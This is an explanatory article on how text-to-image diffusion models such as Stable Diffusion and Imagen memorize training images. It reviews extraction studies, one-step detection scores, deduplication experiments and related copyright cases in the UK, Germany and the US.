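The totals work out to one extracted image for every 3,300 captions, or about 0.03 percent, and one for every 1.6 million generated pictures. The second rate counts each extracted image once, no matter how many times the model produced it.

The clique rule allows an estimate of how many outputs were copies, because each flagged caption produced between 10 and 500 matching outputs. The lower two rows of the table are based on the assumptions that each extracted image came from one caption and that every output in its clique was a near-copy.

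| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Captions tried per extracted image | 350,000 / 107 | about 3,300 |
| Pictures generated per extracted image | 175 million / 107 | about 1.6 million |
| Fewest outputs that copied the 107 images | 107 × 10 = 1,070 | 1 in 164,000 |
| Most outputs that could have copied them | 107 × 500 = 53,500 | 1 in 3,300 |

The share of outputs that copied one of these images was at least ten times higher than one in 1.6 million, and may have been hundreds of times higher.

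The only firm figure is the minimum of 107 memorized images. None of these numbers is an estimate of how common memorization is in Stable Diffusion. Choosing heavily duplicated images raises the rates, while the filter and the threshold lower them by discarding real copies. Nobody knows how large either effect is, so the rates could be too high or too low overall.

It is also unclear how many different pictures the captions represent. Carlini and colleagues describe them as belonging to the 350,000 "most-duplicated examples" in the training set, which could mean 350,000 different pictures or include many copies of the same ones. If they kept every copy, a photo with 300 copies could have filled 300 places on the list. The attack would then have tested far fewer distinct pictures, and its success rate per picture would be higher than one in 3,300.

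The measured rate of copying also depends heavily on the definition of a copy. Somepalli and colleagues flagged 1.88 percent of outputs, about 60 times the 0.03 percent of captions that yielded an extracted image here, even though they used random captions. Their measure also picked up partial copies, so neither percentage can be used to check the other.

### Whether the model contains its training images

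The results bear on a legal dispute over whether Stable Diffusion's weights, the numbers that training produces, contain copies of the memorized pictures. Lemley and Cooper explain that if the weights contain a copy of a protected work, creating the model directly infringed copyright, and so does every download of it, even if nobody ever generates the work. A fair use defense might still apply. If the weights contain only information from which a copy could be produced, the output may infringe but the model itself probably does not. This difference matters a lot for a model that anyone can download, and the High Court found that people in the UK had downloaded later versions of Stable Diffusion many times, perhaps millions.

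In a footnote in both versions of the paper, Carlini and colleagues call their definition of memorization "very restricted". It covers only whether someone can use suitable prompts to make a model generate near-copies of some training images. They add that technical and legal experts are still debating whether this kind of memorization means that a network "contains" its training data, and they do not take a side.

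The main technical argument against the claim that a model contains its training images is about size. In the Getty case, Professor Brox, an expert witness, testified that diffusion models learn the statistics of patterns associated with the words in captions, and that they cannot store all of their training images. The weights of Stable Diffusion v1.4 take up 3.44 gigabytes, while the LAION-5B dataset takes up around 220 terabytes, about 64,000 times as much. The experts agreed that the weights do not directly store the pixel values of billions of images.

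This argument is sound for the collection as a whole, since dividing the file by 160 million images leaves about 21 bytes for each, roughly half the length of the Lotz portrait's caption. But it is little evidence against the model having memorized 107 images. As JPEGs of 50 kilobytes each, they would take up about 5 megabytes, less than 0.2 percent of the file. The model need not divide its capacity evenly. According to the agreed primer, a network can use most of its weights for general patterns and some to memorize individual images.

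The opposing argument is that the detail in a near-copy must come from the weights, because neither the prompt nor the random seed contains it. Lemley and Cooper, who write mainly about language models, treat successful extraction as evidence that the weights encode the work in some form. They compare memorization to a loaded die, which can land on any side but nearly always lands on the same one. For images, the equivalent is a caption that leads to the same picture from almost any seed.

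They also describe training as uneven compression, which keeps a few items almost intact and most of the training data only as a blur. Unlike with an ordinary file, nobody can point to the part of the weights that holds a particular picture, and even the people who build these models usually do not know what the weights retain.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than their competing metaphors suggest. Both can accept that the model reproduces some training images almost unchanged, and that its weights don't store those images as grids of pixels. They disagree about whether the legal term "copy" covers information that becomes a picture only when someone runs the model with the right prompt. The extraction experiments can show which works this question applies to, but they cannot settle it.

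### How courts have dealt with the question

Getty's case looked likely to answer the question for Stable Diffusion, but the company narrowed its claims before the trial ended. It accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK, and it dropped its claim about infringing outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts that had produced Getty's examples. The remaining claim was about imports. UK law forbids importing an "infringing copy", which includes an article whose making would have infringed copyright if it had been made in the UK. Getty argued that the weights met this definition because training had involved copying its photographs, but it did not argue that the weights contained the photographs.

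Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim in November 2025. She accepted that an infringing copy can be intangible, such as a file stored in the cloud, but held that it must have contained a copy at some point. She relied on an earlier case in which a memory chip was an infringing copy only for the fraction of a second that it held copied data. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained or stored a copy of Getty's works, although training had exposed the model to them.

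The judgment is weaker authority on memorized images than it first appears. The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce "images that are nearly identical" to training images, but the judge noted that there was no evidence that the model had memorized any of the works in the case. The owner of one of the 107 extracted pictures could bring that evidence and argue that, even on the judge's reading of the statute, the weights store a copy of their picture. However, the judge also accepted the experts' general view that the model does not store its training data, so the owner would have to persuade a court that memorized images are an exception.

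In December 2025, the same High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal on all of its grounds in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). She called the point important and said that no court had considered it before. She also wanted the final order to record that Getty had abandoned its claims about training and outputs, so that nobody could later say the court had ruled on them. The Court of Appeal hearing was due in 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' preview of the case, *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal may not resolve the status of memorized images, because it is about the meaning of "infringing copy" and Getty does not claim that the weights hold its photographs.

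One week after the High Court's judgment, the Munich Regional Court reached the opposite conclusion about a language model. According to Lemley and Cooper, it found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics that had appeared in its outputs. The two courts applied different laws and had different evidence. The German claimants could point to their own works in the model's output, while Getty had no such evidence by the end of its case.

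American courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorized. A few have rejected the broader claim that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training data, including one in 2023 in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a suit by artists against Stability AI and other companies. Lemley and Cooper stress that these rulings do not cover memorization. The US Copyright Office, however, has stated that anything contained in a model's weights is a fixed copy, because the weights are fixed in a tangible medium. Lemley and Cooper note that it cited no case in support.

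They predict that American courts will take a functional approach, treating the weights as a copy of a work only when it is easy to get that work out of the model. They consider this unsatisfying as policy but the most likely result under current law. The article discloses that Lemley previously represented defendants in several of these lawsuits, including *Andersen*, and states that he had no clients as of July 2026.

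Whether the 107 images would meet such a test depends on what the person extracting them may know in advance. Extraction is easy for someone who already has the caption. Each successful caption produced a near-copy in at least 2 percent of its outputs, so getting one would take at most about 50 attempts on average. For the Lotz portrait, her name was enough. But finding the successful captions took 175 million generated images and a search through the entire training set, which hardly seems straightforward. A court would have to decide whether the effort of finding the right prompt counts.

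In *Andersen*, an American court may get the chance to address this for Stable Diffusion. The artists' amended complaint includes Mostaque's remark that the model is 2 billion images squeezed into a file of a few gigabytes. PayAuthors reports in *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) that copyright claims are going ahead against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. On September 28, 2026, Judge William Orrick extended the schedule for the second time that year, over Stability's opposition. The first expert reports are due on December 8, 2026, and the hearing on class certification and summary judgment is set for September 29, 2027. Orrick wrote that he did not expect to allow further delays, but there is still no trial date.

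## Imagen and the search for images that were not duplicated

Carlini and colleagues also attacked Imagen, because earlier work on language models had found that larger models memorize more of their training data. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes Imagen as a chain of three diffusion models. The base model has 2 billion parameters, compared with 890 million for Stable Diffusion. It generates a 64 × 64 pixel image from the prompt, which two smaller models enlarge to 256 × 256 and then 1,024 × 1,024.

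To save computation, Carlini and colleagues used only the 1,000 most duplicated captions. They generated 500 images for each, or 500,000 in total, about 0.3 percent as many as for Stable Diffusion. They applied the same clique filter, measured the distance from the generated images to each caption's training image, and identified 23 of the 1,000 training images as memorized. They do not report the distances, the duplicate counts or the resolution at which they compared the images. The resolution matters because a match at 64 × 64 pixels involves far less detail than one at 1,024 × 1,024.

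Saharia and colleagues had written that they did not find overfitting to be an issue and that further training might improve the model. They could be right even though Imagen memorized these images. A standard test for overfitting compares the model's average loss on training images with its average loss on unseen images, and a few dozen memorized images among hundreds of millions hardly change the average. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the definition of overfitting may need to include memorization.

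### Why outsiders cannot check the result

Outsiders could not check the 23 images because they had access to neither the model nor its training data. Google released no code or public demo. On the project's web page, *Imagen*, Google Research attributes this to the risk of misuse and to harmful content in the web data used to train the model. The training set had roughly 860 million captioned images, about 460 million from Google's internal datasets and 400 million from LAION-400M, a public predecessor of LAION-5B.

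Carlini and colleagues printed none of the 23 images, and they give different reasons in the two versions of their paper. In the preprint, they write that they cannot provide examples because the training set is not public. In the final version, they withhold the images in line with their rule against exposing private data. Neither reason would apply to an image from the LAION part of the training set, but they do not report how many of the 23 came from there.

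Six of the nine authors worked at Google or DeepMind, and the preprint's table of contributions credits only one author, Milad Nasr, with experiments on Imagen. Nobody outside Google can repeat the experiment or judge how close the 23 copies were. There is no particular reason to doubt the count, though, since the same method gave results on Stable Diffusion that anyone can check.

### Does Imagen memorize more than Stable Diffusion?

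Carlini and colleagues call Imagen's rate "significantly higher" than Stable Diffusion's. It was 23 of 1,000 captions (2.3 percent) for Imagen and 107 of 350,000 (0.03 percent) for Stable Diffusion, or about 75 times as high. But the Imagen captions came from the top of the duplication ranking, while the Stable Diffusion captions extended 350 times further down. If duplication makes memorization more likely, the shorter list should have a higher rate even if the two models are equally prone to memorize.

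A fairer comparison would use the 1,000 most duplicated captions for each model. Carlini and colleagues had the data for this, because the 350,000 captions they tried on Stable Diffusion include its top 1,000, but they do not report how many of the 107 extracted images came from those 1,000. The extraction rate for them could be anywhere from 0 to 10.7 percent. It would match or exceed Imagen's if at least 23 of the images came from those captions.

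The longer list doesn't show which model memorizes more either. Running all of Imagen's 350,000 most duplicated captions would have recovered at least the same 23 images. Those 23 alone would give a rate of 0.007 percent, lower than Stable Diffusion's. The true rate would probably be higher, but nobody has reported it.

Even if both models were tested with the same number of captions, the thousandth most duplicated image in Imagen's training set may have far more or far fewer copies than the thousandth in Stable Diffusion's. A proper test would compare images with similar duplicate counts.

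### Looking for memorized images without duplicates

Most of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion were heavily duplicated in its training data, but Carlini and colleagues argue that the most compelling practical privacy risk would come from images with few or no copies. A picture on hundreds of websites is usually public already, whereas a patient's scan or a family photo may appear in a training set only once. Removing duplicates would not protect an image that appears only once.

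Trying captions of unduplicated images at random would probably extract almost nothing, so the researchers looked for outliers, meaning images unlike anything else in the training set. They drew on research on classifiers, which found that models can expose a small group of unusual training examples even when they protect the average one fairly well. This may be because a model can learn to denoise an ordinary beach photo from thousands of others, but can lower its loss much further on a picture with no similar images by memorizing it.

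Earlier work on classifiers found such examples by training hundreds of models on different subsets of the data and measuring each example's influence. Training even one large diffusion model costs millions of dollars, so Carlini and colleagues used a cheaper score based on CLIP embeddings:

outlier score(x) = (1/1,000) · Σ d(x, y), summed over the 1,000 training images y nearest to x

Here d is the distance between two embeddings. A high score means even the nearest images are far away. The score does not by itself rule out duplicates, because one extra copy would replace only one of the 1,000 neighbors and lower the average by about a thousandth. The researchers report separately that the outliers they extracted had no duplicates.

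In extraction tests on the strongest outliers in each model's training data, Imagen reproduced three of 500 images and Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. At Imagen's rate of 0.6 percent, Stable Diffusion would have reproduced about 60.

The outlier test is better evidence of a difference between the models than the duplicated captions are, because the 10,000 outliers tried on Stable Diffusion included its 500 strongest, which can be compared with Imagen's 500. Three of Imagen's 500 were extracted and none of Stable Diffusion's. This is weak evidence on its own, since if the models were equally leaky, all three extractions would come from Imagen about one time in eight. Stable Diffusion's other 9,500 failures strengthen the case, but those images were less extreme outliers. Imagen's 500 were the most extreme one in 1.7 million of its training images, while Stable Diffusion's 10,000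 were the most extreme one in 16,000.

The three images show that a large text-to-image model can memorize a picture that was not duplicated in its training data, but not how often this happens or how much being an outlier contributes. In the final version, Carlini and colleagues write that extraction from Imagen succeeded "orders of magnitude more often" for outliers, but they report no attempt to extract ordinary unduplicated images for comparison. The attack still required each image's caption. On Stable Diffusion, the clique filter would have missed any outlier that the model reproduced only occasionally.

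### Model size, training time and data

Carlini and colleagues believe that Imagen memorizes more than Stable Diffusion mainly because it has a much higher capacity, meaning that a larger network can store more. They also cite its greater number of training iterations and smaller dataset. This is a conjecture, because they did not vary any of these factors in the large models, and the published training details support only part of it.

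Stable Diffusion's training began with 237,000 steps on the two-billion-image English part of LAION and continued on smaller, filtered subsets, according to its Hugging Face model card by Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser.

| | Imagen (base model) | Stable Diffusion v1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 billion | 890 million |
| Training steps | 2.5 million | about 1.17 million |
| Training images | about 860 million | about 2 billion at first; 160 million according to Carlini and colleagues |
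| Average times the model saw each image | about 6 | about 9 in the last two stages |

The last row is an estimate. Imagen processed 2,048 images per step and 5.1 billion over its whole training, so it processed each of its 860 million training images about six times on average. The Stable Diffusion figure covers its final 740,000 steps and assumes the same batch size and a training set of 160 million images.

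Imagen did train for more steps than Stable Diffusion. Its dataset was smaller than the one used in Stable Diffusion's first stage, but more than five times larger than the 160 million images that Carlini and colleagues cite. Elsewhere in the paper, they introduce Imagen as one of several private models with "larger models and datasets".

Later experiments suggest that training steps and dataset size should be considered together. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, trained models on between 2,048 and 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and recorded when memorization began. The number of steps grew in proportion to the number of images, and shrank in proportion to the batch size. If N is the number of images, B the batch size and c a constant for a given model and learning rate, then

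steps before memorization ≈ c · N / B

Multiplying both sides by B/N shows that the model has trained on each image c times on average. Copying therefore began after about the same number of passes through the dataset, whatever its size. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) reports the same linear relationship for Stable Diffusion after further training on part of LAION.

By this measure, Imagen should have been less likely than Stable Diffusion to memorize an unduplicated image, since it trained on each one about six times on average, compared with about nine for Stable Diffusion. Training time and dataset size therefore would not explain Imagen's three outliers, which makes capacity the more plausible of the proposed causes. However, both averages are rough, and Google may have drawn more heavily on some of its datasets than on others, so Imagen could have trained on those three images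 far more than six times.

Researchers disagree about whether dataset size affects copying when the number of passes over the data is fixed. *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that earlier studies trained longer on their smaller datasets. It reports experiments on face photographs with a fixed number of passes and concludes that dataset size is not an independent determining factor. But Gu, Du and colleagues also fixed the number of passes in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023), and they found noticeable copying with 2,000 or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and almost none with 10,000 or 20,000. Marion and Wu's results may reconcile the two findings, because copying in their larger datasets began after the same number of passes but then increased more slowly.

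Imagen and Stable Diffusion also differ in ways that Carlini and colleagues treated as independent of their results. Imagen's base model works on pixels, while Stable Diffusion works on a compressed grid. Imagen also reads prompts with T5-XXL, a language model with 4.6 billion parameters trained only on text. T5-XXL may distinguish similar captions better than Stable Diffusion's text encoder does, which could make it easier for Imagen to associate one caption with one picture, but nobody tested this on the two models.

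### Evidence from small models

To isolate the effect of size, Carlini and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with 25 million to 130 million parameters to similar image quality, as measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, a membership inference attack identified 17.3 percent of the training images for the smallest model and 42.6 percent for the largest. The increase was uneven, and a model with 58 million parameters could be about as vulnerable as the largest.

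Leakage also rose with image quality. As FID improved during training, the share of training images that membership inference identified at a 1 percent false-positive rate grew from 7 percent to nearly 100 percent. The researchers found this concerning because it suggests that better future models may be less private.

However, the experiment does not separate quality from training time, because the better models were the same models at a later stage of training. According to an appendix to the preprint, the attack identified 5 percent of the training images after the model had processed 5 million examples, and 99 percent after 102 million. Each training set had 25,000 images, so the number of views per image rose from about 200 to about 4,000. Imagen's training averaged six views per image, so the small models had far more opportunity to memorize.

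Membership inference is also an imperfect guide to extraction, and the two attacks can rank images in opposite orders. In the preprint, the CIFAR-10 images that were hardest to identify by membership inference were all duplicates, because a model can learn an image from another copy even when one copy is left out of training. For extraction from Stable Diffusion, heavily duplicated images were the easiest known targets. The outlier effect was also small under membership inference, with a success rate of 95.6 percent for outliers and 94.1 percent for typical images.

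Carlini and colleagues did count extracted images in one comparison of quality, using ready-made CIFAR-10 models and a million generated images from each. OpenAI's diffusion model, with an FID of 2.9, yielded 301 training images, and the original model by Ho and colleagues, with an FID of 3.2, yielded 232. That fits the trend of better models yielding more training images, but two models are very little evidence. The five GANs yielded between 49 and 150 images and followed the trend only loosely. One with an FID of 4.6 yielded 57, fewer than the 95 from a much worse model with an FID of 11.3.

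Gu and colleagues provide more direct evidence about model size because they counted copies. They called an output a copy if its ℓ2 distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. They then looked for the largest training set at which at least 90 percent of a model's outputs were copies. Making the network two and a half times wider raised that limit from about 1,000 images to about 5,000. Adding layers raised it at first and then lowered it, and the limit for a deep model with 138 million parameters stayed between 1,000 and 2,000 images. So the number of parameters alone does not determine how much a model copies.

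Gu and colleagues also found that a model may have the capacity to memorize its training images without doing so. A model trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images produced no copies among 10,000 outputs. When they attached random, meaningless labels to the training images, more than 65 percent of the outputs were copies. Imagen's size may have made its memorization possible, but a difference in how Imagen and Stable Diffusion use captions could also matter.

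## One-step extraction and models trained on deduplicated data

Carlini and colleagues generated 175 million finished images to find about a hundred copies. Webster found in May 2023 that a single denoising step is often enough to tell a memorized caption from an ordinary one. This made it possible to survey two million captions on modest hardware and then check whether models trained on deduplicated data still produce copies.

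### A sharp picture after one step

Webster first repeated the attack on a small scale, prompting Stable Diffusion v1 with captions of some of the most duplicated images in LAION-2B. After only one denoising step, most captions produced a blurry image, but captions of memorized images often produced a clear one that matched the training image.

The blur is the average that the training loss favors when the input is pure static. López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, write this average out for an ideal denoiser that fits its training set perfectly. Given a noisy input y at noise level σ and a caption c, its output is

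D(y, c) = Σᵢ wᵢ · xᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to pᵢ(c) · exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Here the xᵢ are the training images, the weights wᵢ add up to 1, and pᵢ(c) is the share of image i among the images that go with caption c. As the noise level rises, the exponential factors become more alike, so the caption matters more. The first step returns a single picture if nearly all of the caption's share belongs to it, or a blurred average if the share is spread over thousands of pictures.

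A real network only approximates this formula. An ideal denoiser would copy every training image with a unique caption, which Stable Diffusion does not do. The formula explains why copies can appear so early, but not which captions produce them.

### Two scores

Webster's white-box score measures how much the model changes the starting noise in one step. It is called the denoising confidence score:

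DCS(c) = ‖σ₁ε − D(σ₁ε, c)‖²

The starting noise is σ₁ε, and D(σ₁ε, c) is the model's one-step estimate of the clean image. A caption counts as suspicious if its score is above a chosen cutoff. Expanding the square helps to explain why a high score suggests memorization:

DCS(c) = ‖σ₁ε‖² − 2σ₁ · ⟨ε, D⟩ + ‖D‖²

The first term is the same for every caption when the noise is fixed. The middle term is close to zero when the output does not depend on the noise, as with a memorized picture, and lowers the score when the output follows the noise. The last term is larger for a sharp picture than for a blurry average of many pictures, because averaging cancels out their details.

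"White-box" overstates the access this score requires. Webster points out that the attacker doesn't need the model's weights, only control over the starting noise and, for a model like Stable Diffusion, the encoder that compresses images. An ordinary online service would give an attacker neither.

The black-box score uses only finished images, though the attacker must be able to set the number of steps to one. A blur has few edges, while a memorized picture has clear edges in the same places for every seed. Webster generates J one-step images from different seeds, runs an edge detector on each, and counts the pixels where edges keep appearing. This is the edge consistency score:

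ECS(c) = ‖ [ (1/J) · Σⱼ Edge(Gen(c, rⱼ, T = 1)) ≥ γ ] ‖²

Gen(c, rⱼ, T = 1) is the one-step image for caption c and seed rⱼ. Edge turns it into a map with a 1 wherever there is an edge and a 0 elsewhere. The expression in square brackets is 1 for each pixel where the average of the maps is at least γ and 0 elsewhere, so its squared length is the number of ones. With four seeds and γ = 0.75, for example, the score is the number of pixels that have an edge in at least three of the images.

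Webster calls this score crude. Its highest-ranked captions included many false positives, such as textures and pictures that were mostly background. The white-box score was much more precise.

### From two million captions to confirmed copies

Webster started with the captions of the two million most duplicated images in LAION-2B, identified in the earlier deduplication work. Carlini and colleagues had tried only about a sixth as many captions. Webster computed the white-box score for each caption on Stable Diffusion v1, kept the 30,000 with the highest scores (1.5 percent), and ranked those by the black-box score, using four seeds per caption.

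To confirm copies among the top candidates, Webster generated full images and sorted the matches into three types:

- An **exact** copy matches the training image whose caption served as the prompt.
- A **retrieved** copy matches a different training image, which Webster found by searching LAION-2B for the generated picture's nearest neighbors in CLIP's embedding space.
- A **template** copy matches a training image once a mask covers the region that varies, such as the color of a carpet in a furniture advertisement.

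Webster set the cutoff for an exact copy at a squared distance of 0.12 and describes it as slightly looser than the 2023 threshold of 0.15, so the two numbers must be on different scales. If Webster's is a mean squared difference between pixel values running from −1 to 1, it corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of about 0.17, which fits the description. Webster removed false positives by hand.

The test of the black-box score on Stable Diffusion v1 used 30,000 captions already selected with the white-box score, so it was not really a black-box attack. The preselection made the task much easier. The search confirmed 153 copies of all types on v1, or about one for every 200 of these captions, compared with one for every 13,000 of the original two million. On the full set, the crude edge score would have produced far more false positives.

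Webster acknowledges this and says that several evaluations per caption would take too much compute for millions of captions. But four evaluations for each of two million captions comes to eight million, a tiny fraction of what the 2023 attack used, so a true black-box test on v1 seems to have been feasible.

Webster describes the search on Stable Diffusion v2 as purely black-box, presumably because the 30,000 captions came from scores on v1. In that case, the search would have missed any image that v2 memorized and v1 did not.

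### How much computation the method saves

Webster estimates that the edge score needs 2,000 times fewer evaluations of the denoising network per caption than the 2023 attack. That attack generated 500 images per caption, which takes 8,000 evaluations at an assumed 16 steps per image, while the edge score needs four.

The assumption of 16 steps is deliberately cautious, since Webster believes that Carlini and colleagues used 50, which would raise the factor to 6,250. But the calculation leaves out the white-box preselection, which accounts for most of the evaluations in Webster's search.

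| Search | Captions | Evaluations per caption | Total evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webster, white-box score | 2,000,000 | 1 | 2 million |
| Webster, black-box score | 30,000 | 4 | 120,000 |
| 2023 attack at 16 steps | 350,000 | 8,000 | 2.8 billion |
| 2023 attack at 50 steps | 350,000 | 25,000 | 8.75 billion |

Webster's two stages together took 2.12 million evaluations, 1,300 to 4,100 times fewer than the 2023 attack, and covered many more captions. On a single GPU running 50 evaluations per second, or one 50-step image per second, Webster's search would take about 12 hours and the 2023 attack would take 5.5 years.

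These totals cover only the search for candidates. Webster found that generating 500 full images for each of the top captions and applying the 2023 clique filter made the black-box results much more precise. At 16 steps per image, doing this for just 265 captions would take as much computation as the whole search.

The one-step method can also miss captions that only sometimes produce a training image. If a caption leads to a training image from only 2 percent of seeds, the one-step output is probably still a blur, because the other 98 percent of possible pictures dominate the average. The clique filter has an even chance of finding such a caption. Webster describes the number of exact copies as similar to the earlier result, though the list for v1 has 71 and Carlini and colleagues found 94 within their distance threshold.

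### Copies from six models

Webster then looked for copies in the output of five other models. One was DeepFloyd IF, another model that anyone can download. Two others, OpenJourney and Realistic Vision, are versions of Stable Diffusion v1 that users had trained further. OpenJourney was trained on pictures and prompts from Midjourney, and Realistic Vision was trained to produce more photographic results.

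| Model | Deduplicated training data | Exact | Template | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1 | No | 71 | 45 | 37 |
| Stable Diffusion v2 | Yes | 4 | 21 | 0 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| OpenJourney | No | 73 | 29 | 14 |
| Realistic Vision | No | 90 | 32 | 15 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because Webster didn't search every model in the same way. Webster tested DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney only on captions that had ranked highly on Stable Diffusion v1. For Midjourney, Webster entered around 100 prompts by hand and tried different numbers of steps until a copy appeared. The low counts for these two models are partly due to the smaller search.

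The two fine-tuned models show that further training does not necessarily remove memorized images. Realistic Vision produced more exact copies than its base model.

Webster's text reports no exact copies for Stable Diffusion v2, but the table lists four. The table is probably right, because the prompts Webster released, which later researchers widely used as a test set, include four labeled as exact for v2. That count comes from *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026), which also reports 215 template prompts for v2, about ten for each of the 21 template images in the table. This fits Webster's observation that many different captions can lead to the same template.

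The number of copies found also depends on the similarity measure. *Finding DoRI* (2025) tested Stable Diffusion v2.0 on part of Webster's list and kept only image-caption pairs with an SSCD similarity above 0.7. That left 32 clearly memorized images, eight times the number of exact copies in Webster's table. SSCD is less sensitive to local changes than pixel distance, so many of the 32 may be templates.

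### Why template images survive deduplication

From Stable Diffusion v1 to v2, exact copies fell by 94 percent and template copies by only about half. According to Webster, the developers of v2 removed duplicates with a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint of an image's overall appearance. Two files with the same or nearly the same fingerprint count as duplicates, even if one is smaller or more compressed.

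Perceptual hashing compares whole images. Suppose a shop publishes 200 pictures of one room, each with a different carpet. If the carpets change the hash enough, deduplication keeps all 200. The model trains on the same sofa, wall and window 200 times, and can memorize everything except the carpet. Webster found that template images like these had relatively few duplicates by the ordinary count, but probably had many when the varying region was masked.

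OpenAI found a similar case before releasing its image generator DALL·E 2. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes a drawing of a clock at one o'clock that the model reproduced. The training set also contained the same clock at two o'clock, three o'clock and so on. Almost all of the reproduced images that OpenAI studied were simple vector graphics.

Other evidence also indicates that copying survived in the second generation of Stable Diffusion. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* tested v2.1 on the 50 or so groups of heavily duplicated images it had used on v1.4, and found almost no copies. It then compared images generated from 100,000 real user prompts with about 400 million training images. Around 1,200 outputs, or 1.2 percent, had an SSCD score above 0.5. Some were false matches between pictures with simple textures, but the search covered only about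 40 percent of the training data, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

It is unclear how thoroughly the developers deduplicated the v2 data. The training-data paragraph in the v2.1 model card on Hugging Face describes a filter for explicit images but does not mention duplicates. If the developers removed fewer duplicates than Webster assumed, some surviving copies may come from ordinary duplicates they missed.

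### Did deduplication cause the drop?

Kim and No argue that deduplication was not the main reason exact copies became less common between Stable Diffusion v1 and v2. They point to a difference in how the models pad short prompts. The text encoder always receives 77 tokens (words or parts of words), so a short prompt needs padding. Version 1.4 repeats the end-of-text marker to fill the remaining places. CLIP's training concentrates the meaning of the whole prompt in that marker, so the denoising network receives dozens of near-copies of the same summary. Version 2.1 uses a different encoder, OpenCLIP, which pads with exclamation marks.

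Kim and No tested this on 458 prompts that reliably made v1.4 produce exact copies. Erasing the padding embeddings changed the output almost completely, leaving an average SSCD similarity of 0.07 to the original output. Erasing the embeddings of the prompt's own words left a similarity of 0.42. Replacing the padding with exclamation marks, as in v2.1, left a similarity of 0.14.

This is good evidence that v1.4 uses the padding to retrieve memorized images. It is weaker evidence about v2.1, because Kim and No did not train any models. A model that relied on repeated end markers during training would probably fail without them, but one trained with exclamation marks from the start could learn to retrieve its memorized images in some other way.

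A more direct test of deduplication keeps the model's design fixed and changes only the data. Stability AI's researchers ran such a test for *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper that introduced Stable Diffusion 3. They trained two small models with the design of Stable Diffusion 2.1. For one, they removed only exact duplicates from the training data; for the other, they also removed near-duplicates, defined as images with an SSCD similarity above 0.5. They then repeated the 2023 attack with the same numbers of captions and seeds.

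With the original clique size of 10, removing near-duplicates cut the number of suspected copies to a fifth. The number also fell substantially at every other clique size tested. If both models used the text encoder of v2.1, as the description suggests, padding cannot explain the difference. The change in padding may still have contributed to the drop between v1 and v2.

The fivefold reduction is in images that the clique filter flagged as "potentially memorized", not in confirmed copies. The researchers also used the tiled distance, which tends to treat versions of a template as different pictures, so the result provides little information about whether removing near-duplicates also reduced template copies.

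### Duplicates in small datasets

Carlini and colleagues had run a smaller test of deduplication on CIFAR-10. They used a standard tool to remove 5,275 of the 50,000 images, each with a similarity above 0.85 to another image. After retraining, about a million generated images contained copies of 986 training images, compared with 1,280 before, a 23 percent drop that they did not consider substantial. They expected deduplication to work much better on larger datasets, where they had seen a stronger link between duplication and extraction.

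The number of times a model trains on each picture helps explain why. The CIFAR-10 models could train on even a picture without duplicates thousands of times, which gave them many chances to memorize it. Stable Diffusion v1.4 trained on each image roughly nine times, so removing 299 of a photo's 300 copies would cut its appearances in training from about 2,700 to about nine.

López Amado and colleagues added duplicates instead of removing them, training a model on CIFAR-10 with 64 of its images repeated between 2 and 800 times each. A third of the model's outputs (16,605 of 50,000) were copies of those 64 images, which made up about a fifth of the enlarged training set. Because the researchers chose which images to repeat, their result is stronger evidence that duplication causes copying than the duplicate counts of extracted images are.

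Another experiment used a training set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures plus added images, with 1 to 32 copies of each. Among 100,000 generated images, copies of an added image appeared only when the training set contained about eight or more copies of it. This was true even of colored digits that looked nothing like the other pictures.

The model retained traces of some images that had too few copies in the training data to appear in its output. The researchers repeatedly fed the denoiser its own output and measured the highest noise level at which it still returned a given image. With a false-positive rate of 5 percent, this test flagged 88 percent of the added digits from one dataset that never appeared among the generated images, and 26 percent of the added CIFAR-10 pictures. Deduplication can therefore stop a model from producing an image in ordinary use without removing every trace of it.

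The threshold of eight copies applies only to this setup. These models had no captions to direct them toward particular images, so any given output could resemble any image in the dataset. Eight copies among roughly 10,000 images is about one in 1,250. Stable Diffusion's training set is so much larger that the model would hardly ever generate even an image with 100 copies unless prompted with its caption.

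### When the caption is duplicated too

Webster and colleagues suggested in March 2023 that the variety of captions on an image's copies might affect memorization. Two months later, Webster checked how often an image's duplicates shared a caption. The rate was much higher for exact copies than for images picked at random from the two million most duplicated.

This comparison shows an association, but *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* tested the effect directly. The researchers continued training Stable Diffusion v2.1 on small sets of images, including 10,000 from LAION, and showed it some images more often than others. An image kept the same caption every time in one version of the experiment and appeared with 20 different captions from a captioning model in the other.

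More duplication led to more copying when the caption stayed the same. When the captions varied, measured copying fell slightly as duplication increased, although image quality became somewhat worse. The researchers compare captions to keys. The model easily learns a single key that always opens the same picture, while 20 different keys weaken the association.

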